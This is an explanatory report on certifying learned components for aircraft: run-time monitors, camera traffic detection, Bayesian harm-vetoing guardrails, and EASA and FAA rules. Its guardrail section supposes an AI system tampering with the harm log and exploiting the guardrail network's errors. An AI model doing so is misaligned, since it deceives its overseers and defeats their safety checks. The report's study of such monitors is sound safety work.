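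False alarms add risk too. If the monitor switches to the backup unnecessarily once every 100 hours, and the backup fails in 1 of every 100,000 uses, unnecessary switches alone cause a failure once every 10 million hours, which is as large as the risk from missed failures in the independent case.

A second neural network trained on the same images is a poor monitor for the first, as is a second computer running the same program as the first. According to *GURU* (2026), a proposal for automating engineering work with AI, the established defence in digital control systems at nuclear plants is to use different designs. A monitor that uses satellite navigation shares neither the network's camera nor its training data.

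Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers can make very strong claims for a guarded system if the guard is simple enough that it may have no faults. Littlewood applied the same reasoning to the hard-wired shutdown system at Sizewell B. It works for a guard that compares a position with a boundary, but not for one that must recognise aircraft in camera images, because that guard will certainly make some mistakes.

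### Detecting other aircraft with a camera

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software, studied such a recognition task in 2020 and 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting system, which finds other aircraft in images from a nose camera, including aircraft that carry no equipment to broadcast their position. It is meant for small aircraft and helicopters flying by day in good visibility, either to inform a pilot or to guide a fully autonomous aircraft.

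The neural network has a deliberately small role. Conventional software cuts each 12-megapixel image into tiles, and the network examines each tile separately. It draws boxes around the aircraft it finds and assigns each a category and a confidence score. Conventional software then combines the detections over time and passes the results to the collision-avoidance system.

Cima and colleagues propose several out-of-distribution checks. The simplest compare quantities such as altitude, speed and time of day with the conditions the designers planned for. Others measure the brightness and contrast of the image. These work better on small regions than on the whole image, because glare may hide an aircraft in one corner of an otherwise normal picture. Rescaling a dark image to normal brightness doesn't restore the missing detail. A more complex check could use an autoencoder, a network that compresses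 an image and tries to reconstruct it. If the reconstruction is poor, the image is probably unlike the training data. As with other out-of-distribution detectors, some unfamiliar images will pass, and Cima and colleagues call for an analysis of how often this happens.

The system also gives an uncertainty for each aircraft's estimated position. Cima and colleagues want designers to test how well calibrated the network's confidences are, especially if the filter uses them. They discuss recalibration and ensembles but leave the Bayesian treatment of uncertainty to future work.

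The tracking filter starts a tentative track when the network first detects an object and confirms it after further detections. If the network misses the object in a few images, the filter extrapolates its movement. Suppose the network misses a visible aircraft in 10% of images, and the filter drops a track after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance that the network misses the aircraft in any given five consecutive images is 1 in 100,000. But the network may miss a grey aircraft against grey cloud in every image, in which case the filter never starts a track.

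Cima and colleagues expect isolated errors to come from aleatoric uncertainty and runs of errors to come from epistemic uncertainty, which is high where training data are thin. The usual filters are designed for errors that average zero and are uncorrelated over time, so they can fail on epistemic errors. Designers therefore have to look for conditions in which the network performs badly, even if its average performance is good.

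The study also classifies what happens when the system fails. A threat here is another aircraft that could collide with this one.

| Failure | Informing a pilot | Guiding an autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| System lost, with a warning, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| System lost, with a warning, threat present | Minor | Hazardous |
| System lost, no warning, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| System lost, no warning, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
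| Misleading detections, no warning | Major or hazardous | Catastrophic |

When a monitor warns of a failure, a pilot can look out of the window for other aircraft. On the autonomous aircraft, the warning reduces the severity of the failure from catastrophic to hazardous when another aircraft poses a threat, but the system still can't detect that aircraft.

Cima and colleagues argue that the network, the tracking filter and the out-of-distribution monitor should together receive a high assurance level, and that adding an external safety monitor should not lower that level. They do not claim that the complete system meets a particular failure rate. The public version of their study omits the fault tree and the assignment of assurance levels because they are confidential.

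Their reasons are that a simple, safe recovery may not exist, and that a monitor able to recognise every dangerous situation may be as complex as the system it watches. Switching between controllers can also create new hazards. Even a perfect monitor only detects the network's failures, so an aircraft that must detect traffic still needs a working network. These objections are strong for traffic detection but much weaker for keeping an aircraft inside a block of airspace, where the aircraft's position and the boundary are enough to recognise the danger.

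### Tests on runways and in flight

Cima and colleagues also discuss an automated taxiing system that Cofer and colleagues described in 2020. A neural network finds the runway centreline, and a monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation place it too far to one side, if a conventional vision program gives a conflicting result, or if an autoencoder flags the image as unfamiliar. The designers relied on navigation and the conventional program to enforce safety, and did not trust the autoencoder to do so.

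Stopping is a good backup at taxiing speed but a poor one just after landing. If an aircraft is moving at 10 m/s with its heading 2° off, and it brakes at 2.5 m/s² without steering, it stops within 20 m and drifts 0.7 m sideways. At 60 m/s, just after landing, the same aircraft needs 720 m to stop and drifts 25 m, so it would run off the edge of a 45 m wide runway if it started in the middle.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored study, examines this faster case. Its hypothetical system lines an aircraft up with the runway centreline after touchdown, for example because the pilots are incapacitated. The system uses images from cameras on the nose and both wings. Having three cameras protects against one breaking, but sun shining along the runway could dazzle them all. In one scenario a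 human can override the autopilot, and in the other there is no human, so the aircraft itself must be able to keep steering if the network fails.

Paul and colleagues develop safety arguments for this system at the strictest design assurance level but do not report a flight test. *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* reports flight tests of a camera system that detects people on the ground. During the flights, a monitor checked whether conditions stayed within the operational design domain, the declared conditions in which the system is meant to work. A short flight campaign can't produce enough failures to measure the monitor's miss rate. Another FAA report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), reviews run-time assurance and concludes that engineers need better ways to manage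 the uncertainties in learned models.

### Vetoing actions with a posterior over theories

Run-time assurance requires engineers to define danger in terms the monitor can measure. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a more general guardrail for powerful AI systems. The guardrail would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and veto the action if the probability is too high.

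The guardrail keeps a set of theories about how the world works and gives each one a posterior probability based on the data so far. Each theory predicts how likely the action is to cause harm. Suppose three theories about continuing a landing in gusty wind give these results:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gusts | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Strong gusts | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
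| Severe downdraught | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The predictive probability of harm is the sum of the products, about 0.7%. But if the downdraught theory is true, the actual probability is 50%. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a bound that holds under whichever theory is true.

Their simpler theorem uses the theory with the largest product, here the severe downdraught. After enough data, the probability of harm this theory predicts is at least as high as the true probability. This is because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior, and a less probable theory can then have a larger product only if it predicts more harm. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed. It also assumes that the observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution, which is unrealistic for a controller whose actions affect what it observes next.

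A second theorem drops that assumption. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. With α = 0.05, the guardrail in the example keeps the first two theories and bounds the harm at 1%. With α = 0.005, it keeps all three and the bound is 50%. The theorem states that, if

α < δ × P(true theory)

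where P(true theory) is the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest value among the theories kept. This covers all times and all actions at once. Misleading data can lower the posterior of the true theory, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

The condition requires the true theory to have a prior above zero, so the model must not be misspecified. Someone must also know roughly how large that prior is. If the prior is one in a million and δ is one in a billion, α must be below one in a million billion. The guardrail then has to include extremely improbable theories, and some of them will predict harm from almost any action.

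Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated game with ten possible actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features earn a reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all are equally probable at the start. The game "explodes" and ends if a single reward, which includes random noise, exceeds a threshold. The actions with the highest expected rewards are therefore also the most dangerous. Each game lasts up to 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

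When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to one, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the ordinary predictive probability, sometimes better and sometimes worse. For a 95% guarantee in this game, the theorem would require α below about 0.00005, because each theory's prior is 1 in 1,024. With α that low, the guardrail would reject almost every action and the agent would earn little reward, even though the true theory is certain to be on the list.

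The rate of harm also depends on how much risk a guardrail permits per action. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is 93%. A guardrail that used the true theory but allowed actions with a risk of up to 10% still had a high rate of explosions.

A further problem arises if the system can tamper with the record of harm. One theory might define harm as a crash, and another as a crash that appears in the log. While the log is accurate, the data can't distinguish between the two theories. If a crash goes unrecorded, the data favour the second theory, which is wrong. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a guardrail with a small enough α would keep both theories and could veto the first attempt to tamper with the log, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

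The paper lists other open problems, including how to compute the posteriors and how to find the cautious theory quickly enough. A neural network would probably have to approximate both calculations, and the system proposing the actions might learn to exploit the network's errors. Bengio has since developed the approach under the name Scientist AI. This proposed system would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own, and could act as a guardrail for other AI systems.

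### Guaranteed safe AI

This guardrail is part of a wider proposal called **guaranteed safe AI**, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. The proposal has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of actions, a specification of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an action or controller satisfies the specification. The guarantee may be probabilistic. Jeannin and colleagues' proofs for ACAS X have a similar structure, with equations of motion as the world model and a minimum separation as the specification.

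The proposal is much harder to carry out for an AI system that acts in the world at large. Bloomfield and Rushby call it speculative. In their view, engineers can rule out faults in advance only if they thoroughly understand a system and its surroundings, and such understanding is currently infeasible for machine learning. A check against a faulty world model can also approve a dangerous action. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to surround the AI with simpler systems that limit the damage when it fails.

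Bengio and colleagues' version partly meets the objection, because it doesn't require engineers to choose one correct world model. It can keep many theories and give weight to the cautious ones, and it can treat an ambiguous safety specification the same way. But the true theory must still be among those it considers. Bengio and colleagues hope that future bounds could use partial theories, which would explain only what is relevant to a particular danger. Until someone derives such bounds, the objection stands for open-ended tasks. For a narrow task such as keeping two aircraft apart, an adequate partial model may already exist.

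### When doing nothing is unsafe

The simulated game ended if the guardrail rejected every action, but an aircraft can't stop in flight. Suppose it is on a collision course, and the guardrail vetoes any action with more than a 0.1% chance of harm. Continuing has a 2% chance of harm, turning 0.5% and climbing 0.3%. The guardrail vetoes all three, so the aircraft continues by default, which is the most dangerous of the three options.

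The guardrail could choose the least dangerous action instead, but upper bounds on harm don't always rank actions correctly. Climbing might have a true risk of 0.1% but a bound of 20%, because under one improbable theory another aircraft is overhead. Continuing might have a true risk of 5% and a bound of 10%. Both bounds are valid, but choosing the action with the lower bound would keep the aircraft on the riskier course. ACAS X avoids this problem by comparing expected costs and treating "no advisory" as one of the options, although its choice depends on the probabilities in its model.

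A veto is therefore enough for flight only if a safe backup is available whenever the guardrail blocks an action. Before allowing an action, the guardrail has to check that the aircraft will still have a backup afterwards, as the monitor does in the pull-up example. On a landing approach, the usual backup is to climb away and try again. That uses fuel, so the recoverable set has to account for remaining fuel as well as height and speed. If the aircraft has enough fuel for only one more approach, vetoing that landing would leave it with no safe option.

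## What aviation regulators accept

As of late 2026, neither the FAA nor EASA has final rules for components that learned their task from data. To fly one, a manufacturer must agree with the regulator, project by project, on what counts as evidence. The systems in the two best-documented projects only advise a pilot, and their assurance levels, C and D, correspond to failures that are at worst major. Regulators and industry have not agreed on how to show that a learned component is safe enough when its failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

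Probabilistic components that engineers write by hand are easier to certify. Manufacturers can use existing standards for a Kalman filter or the fixed table in ACAS X, because engineers chose the equations and can check the code against them.

### Tracing code to requirements

Developers who follow DO-178C start from written requirements, such as "sound a warning below 500 ft". They link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Inspectors can also trace code back to the requirement it serves, and question any code that has none.

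Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a trained network has no such links. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. People can't interpret individual weights, so an inspector can't point to the weight that carries out a requirement. The network's behaviour comes from its training data. If every training image of another aircraft shows it against blue sky, the network may come to depend on the sky, although no document mentions it.

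Code coverage, a standard check on testing, also stops working for neural networks. Testers of ordinary software measure which parts of the code their tests have run, because code that never ran may hide a mistake. For example, a program that behaves differently above and below 500 ft needs at least two tests to run the code for both cases. In a neural network, every input passes through all the units, so a single image can achieve 100% coverage.

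Developers train networks on powerful computers, but avionics have limited memory and speed, so engineers may store the weights with fewer digits when they move a network to the aircraft. They have to show that the converted network still performs as well as the one they tested.

The industry committee on AI standards also says on its web page (EUROCAE, *WG-114*) that AI systems have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", but engineers can remove most of that non-determinism, for example by freezing the weights.

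### EASA's levels of AI

EASA (2026) described its approach in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators in September. It sorts AI systems by their relationship to the human user (the examples here are invented):

- **Level 0** systems collect and analyse information without dealing directly with the user or feeding a decision. One might sort maintenance records.
- **Level 1** systems assist a person, for example by marking another aircraft on a pilot's display.
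- **Level 2** systems take decisions or actions under human oversight. One might retune the radio while the pilot supervises.
- **Level 3** systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time, as on an aircraft with no pilot.

These levels are separate from the design assurance levels, which depend on the worst effect of a failure. A Level 1 system can still be dangerous if a pilot acts on bad advice. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and asks whether that person can realistically do what is expected of them when something goes wrong.

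EASA publishes guidance in concept papers, which have no legal force of their own. It can make them binding on a project through a special condition, which is a requirement for design features that existing rules don't cover. The special condition *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) obliges an applicant to meet every applicable objective in the concept paper.

### Learning assurance

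EASA calls its counterpart to development assurance **learning assurance**. The aim is enough confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the trained model performs well on inputs it hasn't seen. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the objectives in detail. In outline, an applicant has to:

1. Define the function, the human's role and the operational design domain, such as daylight flight below 10,000 ft with at least 5 km of visibility.
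2. Set requirements for the data, including how completely they cover that domain and how accurate the labels are, and check that the data meet them.
3. Train the model on the ground, freeze it, and keep records that connect the exact version to its data and training runs.
4. Test it against chosen performance measures on independent data.
5. Show that converting the model for the flight computer has not degraded it.
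6. Explain its outputs well enough for engineers to investigate faults and for pilots to use it.

After approval, the operator also needs a way to detect worsening performance or a change in the data the system receives.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, under the second concept paper (Issue 02, March 2024), EASA would initially accept only learned components that are below assurance levels A and B and trained by supervised learning, which uses labelled examples. The component must also meet the full requirements of its own level. The applicant can't claim a lower level just because the component is a small part of a larger system.

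### Generalisation, robustness and uncertainty

One of EASA's objectives asks for a quantified bound on generalisation, meaning a limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs than it did in tests. A standard formula from statistics shows what such a bound can offer. If engineers test a finished network on n independent images that played no part in its development, then with probability at least 1 − δ

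true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 images, an observed error rate of 1% and δ of 1 in 1,000, the margin is 1.9 percentage points, so the true error rate is at most 2.9%. Cutting the margin to one in a million would take about 3.5 trillion images. If the network makes no errors, a sharper formula applies, but supporting an error rate limit of one in a million still takes about 7 million images.

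The bound, like the guarantee from conformal prediction, fails if conditions in service differ from those in the test, or if many of the images come from the same few flights. This is why the operational design domain matters so much to the safety case.

Applicants must examine robustness to small disturbances and noise, as well as to bad weather and other abnormal conditions. EASA managed MLEAP, a two-year research project on practical ways to meet the agency's objectives. The project studied generalisation, robustness, and whether data are complete and representative. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE, and Numalis carried it out, and EASA published their final report.

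EASA lists the uncertainties of machine learning among the main challenges for its guidance. Conventional equipment must also be able to use the probabilities it receives. Suppose a camera system gives an 80% probability that another aircraft is ahead, and the display shows traffic only above 70%. The applicant has to justify the 70% threshold with measured rates of missed aircraft and false alarms, even if the 80% is a Bayesian posterior.

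### Where Bayesian methods fall

EASA's Issue 02 distinguishes statistical methods from machine learning, but the distinction has little practical effect. It comes from the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which listed three kinds of AI: machine learning, methods based on logic and knowledge, and a third group that included statistical approaches and Bayesian estimation. EASA planned to cover all three kinds eventually, but the guidance in Issue 02 applies only to machine learning.

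A Bayesian neural network learns from data, so it counts as machine learning and must meet the same objectives as an ordinary neural network. Those objectives do not apply to a navigation filter whose equations were written by engineers.

ACAS X is harder to classify. Its designers specified the probability model behind its table themselves, but the FAA's roadmap describes it as using risk models "developed through machine learning". By that description, ACAS X is a learned system that already has an accepted standard, but it doesn't count as learned under a narrower definition that covers only systems that infer their behaviour from examples.

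### EASA's proposals of 2025 and 2026

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The rules are meant to apply the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), their scope is Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data.

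The rules were still a proposal in September 2026. Comments had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA also planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general rules to individual parts of aviation such as aircraft design and aerodromes.

In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, the last issue in its current plan, and took comments until 12 August. This issue adds Level 3 systems, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. Applicants can now see how EASA thinks about autonomous aircraft, which the proposed rules of 2025 do not cover.

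### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes **learned AI**, which developers train and then freeze, from **learning AI**, which keeps changing in operation. The adaptive network on NASA's F-15 was an example of learning AI. The FAA wants separate methods for learning AI and will start with learned AI.

The roadmap commits the FAA to using existing safety requirements except where they prove inadequate, and to starting with low-risk uses of AI. The FAA settles new questions in an "issue paper" for each project, which records how the applicant may show compliance, instead of writing general rules first.

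In meetings with industry, Bezzecchi and colleagues report, the FAA described six characteristics of a trained model for which applicants should set requirements and provide evidence. For an imaginary network that recommends a cruising altitude, they would cover:

- **Precision:** how closely the recommendations match the best altitudes in the data.
- **Behaviour:** what the network recommends inside its operational design domain, and what it does outside it.
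- **Expected error:** how far the recommendations are likely to be from the best altitude on new flights.
- **Level of confidence:** a statistical measure of how good the network's calculation is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the recommendation changes if the wind measurement changes slightly.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover every permitted combination of weight, wind and temperature.

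A Bayesian model could help estimate the expected error and the level of confidence. A Gaussian process would also show where the data are sparse.

The FAA's research report of June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. The recommendations go further than the roadmap, which prefers existing methods. The research ran from September 2021 to September 2024, ending nearly two years before the report was published.

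EASA and the FAA use different methods, but in practice both want a frozen model, a declared operational design domain and low-criticality uses first. EASA writes general guidance before it approves products, while the FAA develops guidance from individual products. EASA's objectives also cover the whole learning process, whereas the FAA puts more weight on measuring the finished model. An applicant who satisfies one authority may therefore have to produce different evidence for the other.

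### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, has been writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft and ground equipment. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. If regulators accept it, developers could use it to certify learned components, as they use DO-178C for software.

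SAE International and EUROCAE's joint standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, was still unpublished in late October 2026. Their committee's slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the committee now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

The standard adds a machine learning stage between system design and software development. In this stage, engineers set requirements for the learned component, collect data, train the model and verify it. They then implement it on the flight computer under the usual software and hardware standards. They must also show that the implementation preserves the trained model's performance, which tests of the code alone can't establish.

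According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the standard's first edition will cover only assurance levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A or B. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late to support its rules. The FAA has a more basic objection, that the draft concentrates on how developers build the model and includes too little on evaluating the finished model. Littlewood had a similar doubt about conventional software.

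### Approvals and applications

The table lists the most advanced publicly described projects.

| Function | Assurance level | Role of the human | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a cruising altitude (Collins Aerospace) | D | Pilot decides whether to follow it | FAA has agreed how Collins may show compliance |
| Detecting other aircraft by camera (Daedalean) | C | Pilot receives the information | Under joint FAA and EASA review, no known approval |
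| Warning of a runway overrun | Not public | Pilot responds to the warning | EASA approval expected, no known approval |

Collins's network replaces an algorithm that takes a lot of computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe it as a deliberately easy first case. Engineers can run the original algorithm to get the right answer for any input, so test data is much easier to produce than it is for a camera-based network. The network still had to meet all the usual assurance requirements. In its issue paper, the FAA accepts a method of compliance, which is a step short of approving a product.

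Daedalean's traffic detector is a harder test. EASA had already studied the technology with the company when AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* reported in June 2025 that the two regulators had completed two of four audits. AIN expected certification by the end of that year. In October, AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no safety-critical AI had been certified in civil aviation. A later brief, CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, gave early 2026 as a possible date. That date has also passed, apparently without an approval.

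The detector doesn't learn in flight. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told the aviation journalist Alex Scerri that the company tests the algorithm on separate data, locks it and then loads it into the aircraft. Periodic updates can improve the algorithm, but each one raises the question of how much of the old evidence still applies.

In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named a runway-overrun system as a likely first AI system for EASA to approve, ahead of traffic detection. It would alert pilots that the aircraft may not stop in time.

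None of these projects puts a learned component in control of the aircraft. No accepted standard exists for a network at level A or for one that keeps learning in flight, and both fall outside what the two authorities have said they will consider first.

### Bayesian models as evidence on the ground

A Bayesian model can also help certify an aircraft without being installed on it. Engineers already use slow simulations to show compliance, and a **surrogate model** is a fast approximation of such a simulation. If the surrogate is Bayesian, its uncertainty shows where engineers need to run the full simulation again, as in the case study on loads for electric aircraft.

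Vapour in a fuel tank can ignite only within a certain range of temperature and pressure. US rules for airliners generally limit the average share of operating time a tank spends in this range to 3%. Engineers calculate this average by simulating thousands of flights with randomly chosen air temperatures, flight lengths and fuel properties.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a detailed heat simulation takes an hour per flight, so 10,000 flights would take more than a year on one computer. Engineers simulate 300 flights, fit a Gaussian process to the results, and use it to predict the other 9,700 in seconds. The estimated fleet average is 2.7% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, which implies about a 0.1% chance that the true average exceeds 3%.

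That conclusion depends on the surrogate's errors. Errors that vary randomly between flights mostly cancel in the average, but errors shared by many flights don't. If a tenth of the flights take off in extreme heat, and the surrogate understates the flammable time on those flights by 5 percentage points, the true average is 3.2% and the tank fails the requirement. Engineers could find this error by running the detailed simulation for more hot-weather flights, but not by simulating more flights with the same surrogate. They also have to check the detailed simulation against temperatures measured in real tanks.

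Under a principle in EASA's September 2026 paper, such a tool may not need qualification (showing that it is reliable enough for its job) if engineers fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without such checks, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A surrogate that only picks which flights to simulate in detail would therefore need less evidence than one whose 2.7% figure goes into the compliance report unchecked.

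This use avoids many of the difficulties of running a learned model in flight. Engineers have months to investigate a doubtful prediction, and they are estimating an average of a few per cent, which they can measure with a few thousand simulations.

### Too strict or too lax

The complaint that the rules hold back safer aircraft comes mainly from industry. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that if the FAA and EASA don't agree on a common process, manufacturers will have to certify the same system twice, and the cost may keep useful technology out of aircraft, such as systems that detect obstacles or find casualties in poor visibility. They give no estimate of the accidents that delay might cause, and their employers would benefit from cheaper certification. But the FAA also acknowledges in its roadmap that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to adoption.

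The argument is strongest for systems that add to what a pilot does. Suppose a pilot overlooks 40% of approaching aircraft and a camera system misses 10%. If the misses are independent, both miss only 4%. Even if the pilot relied on the camera so heavily that they overlooked 90%, both would miss only 9%, though false alarms would reduce the benefit. Certification focuses on what happens when the system fails, so this improvement may count for little. On an aircraft with no pilot, the same camera would miss 10%, which is a good reason to treat the two cases differently.

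Others worry about approving systems too easily. The FAA objects to ED-324 partly because a developer could follow every step of a process and still produce a poor model. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to surround AI with simpler systems out of a similar worry. CAPA reports that 66.7% of the aviation professionals who answered an EASA survey rejected at least one of the AI uses they were asked about, and respondents raised concerns about performance limits and accountability.

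In November 2026, House Democrats raised similar questions about AI used on the ground. They asked the FAA for details of the safety testing, staff training and oversight behind SMART, an AI system for air traffic management (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). The FAA is deploying SMART itself, so the aircraft certification process does not apply to it.
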